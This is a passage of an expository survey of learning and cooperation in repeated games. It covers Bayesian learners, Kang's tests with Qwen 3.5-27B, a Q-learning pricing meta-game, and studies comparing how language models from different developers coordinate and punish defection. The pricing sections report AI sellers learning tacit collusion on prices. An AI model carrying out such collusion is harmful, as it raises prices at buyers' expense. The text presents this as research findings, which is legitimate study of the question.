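Even a small initial probability on the partner's true strategy can limit how often the partner surprises an agent. Suppose the agent gives that strategy a probability of 1%, and the strategy never randomises. Under these initial beliefs, the probability of the partner's actions so far can't fall below 1%, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. But this probability falls by at least half whenever the partner does something the agent thought had no more than an even chance. Seven halvings would take it below 1%, so the agent can be this surprised at most six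 times, even in an endless game.

The calculation doesn't limit when the surprises happen or how much harm they do. If the partner uses a grim trigger, a single wrong guess can end cooperation.

### How accurate learners can lose cooperation

This example repeats the earlier clash between the two-round cycle and steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but with players that learn. At γ = 0.9, the first agent's preferred cycle has it defect in every even round. It assigns an 80% probability to a partner that accepts this and a 20% probability to one that cooperates until the first defection, then defects forever. Both kinds of partner cooperate in the first two rounds, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting.

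From round 2 onwards, the cycle is worth 35.3 to the first agent if the partner accepts it and 12.1 if not, for an expected value of 30.6. Steady cooperation is worth 30, assuming neither kind of partner objects to extra cooperation, so the agent defects.

The partner initially expects steady cooperation. It assigns 80% probability to the first agent always cooperating unless provoked, 16% to it cooperating once and then defecting forever, and 4% to its actual strategy. The first agent's defection in round 2 rules out the first possibility, so the partner now assigns 80% probability to permanent defection. It expects a payoff of 10.6 from defecting in round 3 and 10.4 from cooperating, so it defects.

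The first agent cooperates in round 3, as the cycle requires, and gets 0. Each agent now knows what the other was doing, but the first agent has seen its partner retaliate, and the partner knows how the first agent will respond. Both defect from round 4 on.

This outcome is consistent with the theorem. Both agents gave some probability to the truth and chose the best response to their beliefs, and from round 4 both predict perfectly and play an equilibrium. However, they get only 1 per round in that equilibrium, while steady cooperation would have given them 3.

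If the first agent had been less than about 77% confident that its partner would accept the cycle, it would have cooperated in round 2. Both agents would then have earned 3 per round, and the first would never have learned how its partner responds to defection. Two learners can therefore settle on good or bad equilibria depending on their initial beliefs.

### When the best response is not on the list

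A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the partner is also learning. Suppose each of two agents thinks its partner is equally likely to use tit-for-tat or to cooperate unconditionally. At γ = 0.9, the best plan is to defect in round 1, then cooperate in round 2 while observing the partner's move. If the partner retaliates, it is using tit-for-tat, and the agent should cooperate from then on. Otherwise, the agent should defect forever. This plan has an average payoff of 33.7, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

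When two such agents meet, both defect in round 1. Neither of the strategies they considered opens with a defection, so each agent sees a move it thought impossible, and Bayes' rule doesn't define how to update on it. Each agent's perfect planning led it to a strategy that the other had not considered. Adding this strategy to both agents' lists may not help, because the best response to the longer list may be yet another strategy.

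The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this difficulty extends beyond short lists. The strategies that players can learn to predict often don't overlap with the strategies that are optimal for them. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, attributes the contradiction to requiring players both to keep a grain of truth and to respond perfectly after every possible history.

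Thomas Norman's 2022 answer requires players to predict accurately and respond well only along the path that play actually takes. They can be wrong about what would have happened on other paths.

Norman found that learning and good responses still can't be combined in some games. In these games, committing to any single action and letting the others respond gives every player less than its minimax payoff. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, a player whose next move is known loses every round, but would break even on average by choosing at random. The prisoner's dilemma is not in this class, because a player who commits to defection gets its minimax payoff of 1. Bach or Stravinsky is not in it either, because committing to a concert can be an advantage.

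Norman's condition is enough for predicting play, but agents can meet it without learning each other's punishment triggers, which only matter off the path.

### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Kang extends these results to language models. The earlier theory assumes that players always choose the best action given their beliefs, and Kang cites evidence that language models don't. Their behavior looks more like picking one plausible explanation and acting on it.

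Kang's model of this behaviour has two steps. The agent draws one possible partner strategy at random, according to its current beliefs, and then plays the best response to that strategy. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the possible strategies have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the agent loses at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

compared with the best response to its beliefs as a whole. This is the probability that two separate draws would give different strategies. With two equally likely strategies the limit is 0.5. It falls to 0.18 when one strategy has a probability of 90%, and to 0.02 at 99%. As the agent becomes surer of its partner, the randomness in its choices matters less and less.

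Kang proves that if all the agents behave like this, their play eventually comes as close as desired to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem doesn't specify how many rounds this takes. It excludes the games that Norman excluded, and it assumes that each agent sees all past actions and carries out the plan it has chosen. In one version the agents know their payoffs, and in another they learn them from noisy private rewards.

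Two further assumptions matter more for separately trained agents. The first is that each agent considers a finite set of possible partner strategies, and that this set includes the partner's actual strategy. Kang points out that if a learner's initial beliefs and its rules for updating them and choosing actions are fixed, its behaviour amounts to a single strategy, however much its actions change. But a set of simple rules such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger doesn't include that strategy. The assumption therefore avoids much of the difficulty that Nachbar identified.

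The second is that play eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would give the agent a different decision problem. If both tit-for-tat and grim trigger are on the menu, steady cooperation never rules out either, though the ambiguity would matter only after a mistake. Kang avoided this ambiguity in the experiments by leaving out strategies that share the intended arrangement's cooperative path and form of punishment.

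Kang also considers agents that predict only the partner's next action and choose the best immediate reply. These agents converge to an equilibrium of the stage game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. They may predict each other perfectly, but they don't account for how current actions will affect later ones.

### Tests with Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight language model, in five repeated games. Two were versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky. In another, two sellers could take turns running promotions. In another, a helper could support a recipient who might not work. In the remaining game, a seller could offer good or bad products, and a buyer decided whether to buy.

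Each condition had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. From round 200 on, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. The scores cover rounds 190 to 200.

The model played in one of three ways. In the first, it answered directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the partner's next action and then chose its own. In the third, it named a strategy the partner might be using, and software built around the model did the planning by simulating possible replies to that strategy and choosing the most profitable one.

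| Share of late rounds matching | Direct answer | Predict, then act | Infer a strategy, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100% in four games, 0% in the fifth | 100% in all five | 100% in all five |
| The cooperative arrangement in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 99.5% to 100% |
| The same arrangement, with payoffs unknown | 0% to 10% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 79% |

The first row uses a lenient measure, which counts a round as a success if the actions match either a stage-game equilibrium or the path of a chosen cooperative equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection counts as much as mutual cooperation. In four of the five games, two of the four possible action pairs count, so agents choosing at random would score 50%. The measure also ignores punishment, so two agents that always cooperated would score 100%, even though anyone could exploit them. Kang accepts that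 a high score is not evidence of cooperative reasoning and says that most play was at the stage-game equilibrium.

In the second row's experiment, Kang had already chosen the equilibrium, so its much better results are less encouraging than they look. The prompt described one cooperative arrangement in full, including its punishments, and asked the agent to expect that its partner might well follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the arrangement was steady cooperation, with three rounds of retaliation after a defection and no counter-retaliation by the offender. The third experiment kept this guidance but hid the payoffs.

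Kang acknowledges that the prompt makes it easier to select an equilibrium, and says the experiment tests whether agents can carry out an arrangement once they have favourable beliefs about their partner. The prompt works much like an agreement between developers. The two simpler methods failed completely with the same information, which shows that agents need to look ahead to follow such an agreement.

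All three experiments also paired two copies of the same model, so the agents had the same training. In the second and third experiments, they also had the same description of what to expect. Researchers could test equilibrium selection by telling one agent to expect steady cooperation and the other to expect turn-taking, but none of the three experiments did this.

The helper game shows that a "cooperative" equilibrium can be far from fair. In its stage-game equilibrium, the helper helps, the recipient doesn't work, and both get 0. In the arrangement described in Kang's prompt, the recipient works, which gives the helper 2 and the recipient −1. The total is higher, and the arrangement is stable because the helper can hold the recipient to −2 if the recipient refuses to work. But the recipient would be better off in the stage-game equilibrium, which the experiment treats as the failure to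 cooperate. A developer whose agent would be the recipient would have no reason to describe Kang's arrangement in the agent's prompt.

### Choosing a policy and a speed of adaptation

A developer whose agent will be in use for a few months needs to know how much it will earn while it learns. Luo and colleagues studied this in the two-seller market described earlier. They first confirmed that most frozen Q-learning sellers earned less than the competitive profit when paired with partners from other training runs. They then let sellers adapt and asked which combination of pretrained policy and learning rate a developer should choose.

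This is a game between developers, like the learning game that Clifton describes, and Luo and colleagues call it a meta-game. They trained 1,000 policies and used the two scores described earlier to select policies of three kinds. Competitive policies cooperate little even with their training partners, naive colluders do well only with those partners, and robust colluders also do well against a best response. A developer could also start with an untrained policy. Luo and colleagues simulated matches between ten combinations of policy and learning rate, never pairing sellers that had trained together. They then looked for equilibria in the developers' choices.

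With equal production costs, in one equilibrium both developers choose naive colluders with the fastest learning rate. After 10,000 rounds, these sellers reach about 70% of full collusion. In another equilibrium, the developers choose this option about half the time and robust colluders the rest, and their sellers reach about 50%. Pairs that trained together exceed 80% with little or no adaptation.

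At one price change every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take a little over three months. Rematched sellers in earlier experiments took much longer to relearn, needing tens of thousands of rounds. The sellers here still lose profit while they adapt. The 70% leaves out most of that period because it is a running average over 100 rounds. Averaged over all 10,000 rounds, their profit is 0.28 per round, about halfway between the competitive profit of 0.22 and the fully collusive profit of 0.34.

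The developers could earn slightly more if both used untrained sellers that learn quickly, but each would be tempted to make a different choice. The table gives average profits over 10,000 rounds, with both kinds of seller using the fastest learning rate.

| | Other chooses untrained | Other chooses naive colluder |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose untrained** | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.27, 0.31 |
| **Choose naive colluder** | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.28, 0.28 |

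This is a prisoner's dilemma between the developers, in which choosing a naive colluder is the equivalent of defecting.

The existence of two equilibria also means that the developers still face a selection problem, as they did when choosing a training method.

### Why fast learners are easy to exploit

Learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.5. At 0.5, a single visit to a cell in a seller's table replaces half of the old estimate. At 0.005, this takes about 138 visits. A fast learner can therefore abandon a bad policy quickly, but its rival can also teach it quickly. If the rival keeps to a pattern of prices that favours itself, the fast learner settles on its best reply to that pattern, even if that reply earns it little.

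Average profits for fast naive colluders and slow robust colluders show who benefits.

| Pairing | Over 10,000 rounds | Over 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fast with fast | 0.28 each | 0.27 each |
| Fast with slow | 0.24 for the fast seller, 0.28 for the slow one | 0.23 for the fast seller, 0.27 for the slow one |
| Slow with slow | 0.24 each | 0.24 each |

When a seller adapts quickly, all the benefit goes to its partner. Over 10,000 rounds, a seller earns 0.28 if its partner adapts quickly and 0.24 if its partner adapts slowly, and the seller's own speed doesn't change these figures to two decimal places.

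Over 3,000 rounds, or about a month, a fast seller facing a slow one earns 0.23, compared with the 0.24 another slow seller would earn, because the fast seller has less time to recover its early losses. In the equilibrium for this shorter period, developers choose the slow robust colluder 83% of the time.

Luo and colleagues find that naive colluders benefit from a fast learning rate because they have weaknesses to correct, while robust colluders mostly do better by changing little. The two developers don't have to choose exactly the same rate. When Luo and colleagues offered rates between 0.3 and 0.7, the equilibrium combined rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and still reached about 40% of full collusion.

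The sellers' initial profit estimates matter too. The sellers never tried prices at random during these matches, but in the main experiments their tables started with optimistic estimates, set at the level of profits under full collusion. When a price earned less than its estimate, the seller lowered the estimate and might then switch to another price, so high initial estimates led it to explore. With lower initial estimates, a seller was more likely to keep the prices it was already choosing.

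When developers could choose either kind of estimate, the equilibrium consisted entirely of robust colluders with pessimistic estimates. Two of these sellers with the fast learning rate average 0.25 each. Two optimistic naive colluders average 0.28 each, but pessimistic robust colluders exploit them when the two types meet. A developer's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other developer to believe, which is close to Clifton's prior selection problem.

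### When the sellers' costs differ

Cooperation falls much more when one seller has a cost advantage. Luo and colleagues gave one seller a production cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0.8. In equilibrium, the low-cost developer always chooses a competitive policy, usually with the slowest learning rate. The high-cost developer always chooses the slowest rate, usually with a robust colluder as its policy.

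Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists, because the low-cost seller has more to gain from undercutting. Their profit figures suggest that a little collusion survives. In the most likely pairing, the high-cost seller earns an average profit of 0.19 and the low-cost seller 0.36, compared with 0.17 and 0.31 under competition. The combined increase of 0.07 is about a quarter of the joint gain available from full collusion, and most of it goes to the low-cost seller.

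Calvano and colleagues found a collusion index of 76% when one seller's cost was twice the other's, but their sellers had learned together with identical settings. In the meta-game, each developer chooses what is best for its own position, and neither seller has adapted to the other in advance. Learning may still be easier in this test than in practice, because each developer knows the other's costs when it chooses.

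Equal positions don't guarantee good results either. Two sellers colluded less when both had a cost of 0.8 than when both had a cost of 1, although there was more profit to share at the lower cost. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the larger reward for undercutting.

### Restarting cooperation after it breaks down

Luo and colleagues also ran a smaller version with GPT-5 mini, using four prices and 50 rounds. They varied the model's instructions and the history of play it saw beforehand. Most versions behaved like grim trigger, and once cooperation broke down, their prices usually stayed competitive. With so few rounds, an early misunderstanding could decide the whole match.

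One version sometimes restarted cooperation. It had seen a history of play against tit-for-tat, and its instructions suggested predicting the other seller's strategy and responding to it. Even after a long period of competitive prices, it kept trying high prices, and with two of the other versions it gradually brought prices back up.

The persistent version's attempts to raise prices cost it money, because a seller that raises its price alone loses customers. With one of its two partners, it averaged a profit of 0.23 over the 50 rounds, barely above the competitive level, while its partner averaged 0.25. With the other, which had been shown a history of play against a robust Q-learning policy, both sellers averaged 0.31. The persistent version and this second partner were the only two versions that appeared in the equilibria of the developers' game. Every match was between versions of the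 same model.

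## Language-model agents from different developers

The pricing agents in earlier sections learned how to cooperate from a single partner. Language models learn first from a huge body of human writing, and models from different companies share much of that material, including textbook accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, advice about taking turns and arguments about fairness. Two such models are less independent than two learners that began with no knowledge, so they might choose the same equilibrium even if their developers never communicated.

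Similarity alone doesn't guarantee that two models will coordinate. Suppose two models playing Bach or Stravinsky both choose Bach 90% of the time, whichever composer they are supposed to prefer. Their choices match in 82% of rounds, compared with 50% if both chose at random. If each model instead chooses its own favourite 90% of the time, the two are just as similar, but their choices match in only 18% of rounds.

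Models from different companies also differ because each company trains its model further with its own examples and rewards. Companies regularly replace their models with new versions, and customers add their own instructions.

### The first tests of mixed pairs

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. Every model played many two-player, two-action games against every other model and a copy of itself, in both positions. The models knew that each game lasted ten rounds.

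The models' high scores in the prisoner's dilemma don't mean that they cooperated. Akata and colleagues divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. In their main version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 points and a lone defector gets 10, so two models that always cooperated would each score 0.80. GPT-4 averaged 0.87 over the whole family of such games, largely by defecting.

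The models did worse in Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky. In this version, if both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. When a scripted partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so their choices matched in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 would score 50 points and its partner 35. If GPT-4 had alternated in step with its partner, each would have scored 85.

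GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next choice, its predictions were correct from the fifth round on. Asking for this prediction before each choice improved its coordination, including with human players.

GPT-4 also had trouble coordinating with text-davinci-003. Each model tended to choose its own favourite, and GPT-4 only occasionally gave way. Both models came from OpenAI, so having the same developer wasn't enough to give them a shared convention.

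### Newer models in Battle of the Sexes

Later models vary widely in how well they coordinate. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested four of them over repeated rounds of the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated well from the start and almost perfectly by the end. GPT-4o started badly and improved to moderate coordination, Mistral Large stayed somewhat misaligned, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The results are for each model separately, so they don't show how well Claude would have coordinated with Llama.

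In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models play single rounds with copies of themselves and told each model that its partner was a copy. A score of 1 means the highest possible total payoff, and 0 means the payoff in the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike. In the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game used earlier, where matching pays one player 3 and the other 2, a score of 0 corresponds to matching 48% of the time and a score of 0.5 to matching 74% of the time.

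Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Some small open-weight models did much worse than players who randomise. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes. In the symmetric game, that score would mean the copies matched only about 6% of the time, as if each nearly always chose the option it favoured.

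The strongest models have therefore improved since GPT-4, at least when playing with copies of themselves. A model that knows it is playing a copy can reason that its partner will think as it does, but it can't rely on this with another company's model.

### Focal points from shared writing

The best evidence that models share conventions comes from games where the players' interests don't conflict. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham in which people tried to pick the same answer as a stranger. The main comparison pooled seven open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. Each question was a single round with no communication.

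When asked simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, the models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. People used cultural associations that the models often missed. The models tended to choose options that were central in some way or to rely on the order of the list.

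Relying on list order is risky for agents from different developers. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Two models that do this will match if they see the same list, but not if their developers order the options differently. More reasoning didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse.

Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised the mixed pool's match rate to the human level or above, while asking for the most salient option had little effect. A short shared instruction can therefore help, as it did in the cat-and-dog game described earlier.

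In the same study's game about shares, two players sit at different places on a board and decide, for each of several disks, which of them should get it. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Aharon and colleagues matched models with choices recorded from university students.

| Model | Model's average payoff | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
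| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |

The larger model earned no more, but its partners did much better because the two sides disagreed less. Its results resembled those of a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearest player. Such a rule could serve as a focal point for strangers who must divide something, although this game lasts one round and the partners were people.

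### Seats and labels in twelve pairings

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* tests pairs of different models in repeated games. The four models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, come from two companies. Each model played each of the others in both player positions, making 12 ordered pairings. The pairs played four games of 50 rounds, with ten repetitions of each pairing.

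In Battle of the Sexes, player A prefers Opera and player B prefers Football. When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings chose Opera in most or all rounds. The model playing as B accepted the smaller payoff even though its prompt listed a higher payoff for Football. Copies of the same model also settled on Opera when they coordinated. Models from both companies therefore seem to share a convention that lets them coordinate without discussion.

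It isn't clear what convention the models followed. Opera was also the first option listed, so they may have favoured the first option or the first player. Either habit works as long as both agents see the same description of the game. But two companies would probably each describe the game from their own side and might list their own preferred outcome first. If both agents chose the first option, they would fail to coordinate in every round.

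The convention also weakened when copies reasoned before answering, because player B then kept choosing Football. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the actions match and the other wins if they differ, seat A led by as much as 64 points when the models answered directly. When they reasoned first, seat B had the advantage in 11 of the 12 pairings. A developer can't assume that a seat will keep its advantage if the prompt changes.

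Developers also can't rely on the three larger models to always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, as they did in the results described earlier. Relabelling "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square" reduced cooperation to between 36% and 52% in tests with copies. With the original labels, the models mostly defected when they reasoned first. Two companies could therefore start from the same model and deploy one agent that cooperates and one that defects.

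### When similar agents need to act differently

Similarity can make turn-taking harder, because turn-taking requires agents to accept different roles at different times. Sinishaw and colleagues included a game in which copies of a model gain only by choosing different actions. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 because two copies with the same information tended to make the same choice.

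In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a repeated version of this problem with Gemini, GPT and Claude models. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that requested at random, with a probability matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it in 26% to 31% of rounds.

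Mori and Johnson argue that agents with similar reasoning synchronise their requests. The overload rate alone doesn't prove this, because three agents sharing one unit would have an overload rate of about 72% if each independently made a request in 65% of rounds. The runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways. Still, these agents failed to take turns over 30 to 100 rounds, even though they could see how many agents had made requests in recent rounds.

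### Differences between companies, versions and instructions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Sixteen models played one another, copies of themselves and scripted strategies. The other nine, which include the strongest models, played only the scripted strategies. The options were labeled with neutral letters such as J and F, in random order.

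Cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates aren't fully comparable, because GPT-5 Nano played against other models and Opus 4.6 didn't, and an agent that returns cooperation will cooperate more often when its partners do. But Opus 4.6's high rate suggests that some newer models can cooperate without the word "cooperate" in the prompt.

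Changes between versions are easier to compare, because the models below all faced the same kinds of opponent.

| OpenAI model | Cooperation | Google model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

The study concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size or generation does. But the table shows that models from a single developer can differ widely, so a compatibility test on one version may be a poor guide to the next. An agent that cooperated well with GPT-4o Mini could face constant defection after that partner is upgraded.

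Models were much more alike in coordination games, where their success rates ranged from 62% to 85%. The study treats this as evidence of convergence, but models with similar success rates can favour different equilibria, and players still failed to coordinate in many rounds.

Models also differed in how they handled a known final round. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. A defection in the final round lowers the partner's payoff in that round only, but a partner that expects it may defect earlier.

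Instructions can add to these differences. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that the same instruction to be "rational" moved some models in opposite directions. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that coordination in Battle of the Sexes varied substantially with the prompt's language. In English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better when they couldn't exchange messages.

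*DICE* (2026) reports that small changes in prompts, random sampling or how much of the context a model sees can completely change a group of models' joint behaviour. It attributes much of this instability to equilibrium selection and proposes an entropy-based method that makes the equilibrium unique. One version learns how to adjust the prompts of frozen models, which is practical for a designer who controls the whole system but harder for rival companies to use.

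### Payoffs in a mixed population

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much mixed groups of models gain from repetition. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The models played every possible match-up, including those against copies of themselves, in four social dilemmas. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models could see the previous three rounds.

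On the study's scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 when they played once and 0.59 when they played repeatedly, so even with repetition, mixed groups missed about two-fifths of the available gains.

Some of this loss occurs simply because agents don't cooperate, rather than because their equilibria clash. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected on the first move of repeated games in two of the four dilemmas. These were a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount and the lower bidder gains at the other's expense. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also often failed to choose the better equilibrium in a stag hunt.

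Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Average payoffs in repeated games rose to 0.99. This suggests that users who keep switching to the most successful models could end up with compatible agents, but two companies meeting for the first time haven't gone through that process. Some models also did less well against the final populations, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaging 0.81 and GPT-5.2 averaging 0.79.

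Changing the chance of another round to 70% or 90% made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. This is not very surprising, because all three settings were above the thresholds at which grim trigger becomes an equilibrium (γ = 0.5) and risk-dominant (γ = 0.67) with that game's payoffs.

Mixed groups did better when they could make agreements. In one version, each agent proposed a contract with payments between players. The agents voted on the proposals, then decided whether to accept the winning one. Average payoffs reached 0.80 without any selection among models. Voting lets agents settle on one arrangement before they act, but the payments must be enforceable.

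The experiment provides little evidence about disagreements over how to divide gains, because each dilemma has an obvious cooperative outcome that gives everyone the same number of points. Inequality and social norms almost never appeared in the models' written reasoning. The models had instructions to maximise their own points, so they might reason differently when acting for a company that cares about fairness.

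Za and colleagues found that their models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when they believed the other player's choices were correlated with their own. This may help explain why GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did well in single-round dilemmas when they knew they were playing copies, while every model in *CoopEval* except GPT-4o nearly always defected in single rounds. Shared training could therefore encourage cooperation if agents believe that it makes them choose alike, though that belief would be dangerous if it were wrong.

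### How models respond to a defection

Much less evidence exists on punishment triggers than on cooperation rates. The table shows what the main studies can reveal about shares and punishment.

| Study | Partners | Rounds | Shares | Response to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Mixed pairs, copies, scripts and people | 10 | Tested in Battle of the Sexes | One scripted defection |
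| *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* | Mixed pairs and copies | 50 | Tested in Battle of the Sexes | Only to a partner that keeps defecting |
| *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* | Mixed pairs and copies for 16 models, scripts for all 25 | Mostly 10 | Tested in Battle of the Sexes | Averages over all partners |
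| Tewolde and colleagues | Mixed groups and copies | 5 on average | Equal outcome available in every dilemma | Averages by the partners' last actions |
| Aharon and colleagues | Mixed pool, and recorded human choices | 1 | Tested in the disk game | None |
| Sinishaw and colleagues | Copies | 1 | Tested in Battle of the Sexes | None |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | Copies | One decision after a preset outcome | Not tested | One action after a breach |

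Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a script that defected once and then always cooperated. This looks like grim trigger, but win-stay, lose-shift responds to that script in the same way, as an earlier section showed. Defecting forever was also the most profitable response, because the script never retaliated. When they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again, so its punishment rule depended partly on the prompt.

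Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round, and the paper's figures imply that its larger partners cooperated in no more than about three of the 50 rounds on average. Against a constant defector, a win-stay, lose-shift player would have cooperated in 25 rounds, one that punishes each defection for three rounds in 13, and a tit-for-tat or grim trigger player in one. The larger models therefore played more like tit-for-tat or grim trigger, but we can't tell which, because Llama-3-8B never returned to steady cooperation.

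The comparison of 25 models reports how often each one cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The study describes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as closer to grim trigger. The last column can't support this distinction, since both rules defect right after a partner does. GPT-4.1 returned to cooperation less often than Gemini 3 Pro, even though the study classes Gemini 3 Pro as less forgiving.

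The first column is more useful, because an agent using grim trigger keeps defecting after its partner returns to cooperation. But defecting in the last round also lowers this figure. An agent that returned its partner's cooperation in every round except the tenth would score at most 89%.

Small differences in forgiveness could matter in longer games. If the rates in the last column applied in every round, two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that were both defecting would take about 11 rounds on average before either cooperated. Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash would take about 167 rounds, and a mixed pair about 21. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates average over very different opponents and the games were too short to show such delays.

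Other studies disagree on how forgiving models are. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 initially trusted opponents that chose at random, then behaved somewhat like grim trigger. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched models with 240 established strategies and found that the models retaliated but were also generous, and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. Za and colleagues report marked differences in forgiveness among their seven models. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) covers GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, but each model played only against a matched copy of itself or one of four fixed strategies.

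None of the studies in the table tests whether models from different companies have compatible punishment rules. Such a test would force a single defection between two cooperating models, then follow both until they recover or clearly fail to. It would need longer games with no known final round. With an 80% chance of another round, as in *CoopEval*, only 13% of games last ten rounds or more, which leaves little time to see whether cooperation returns.
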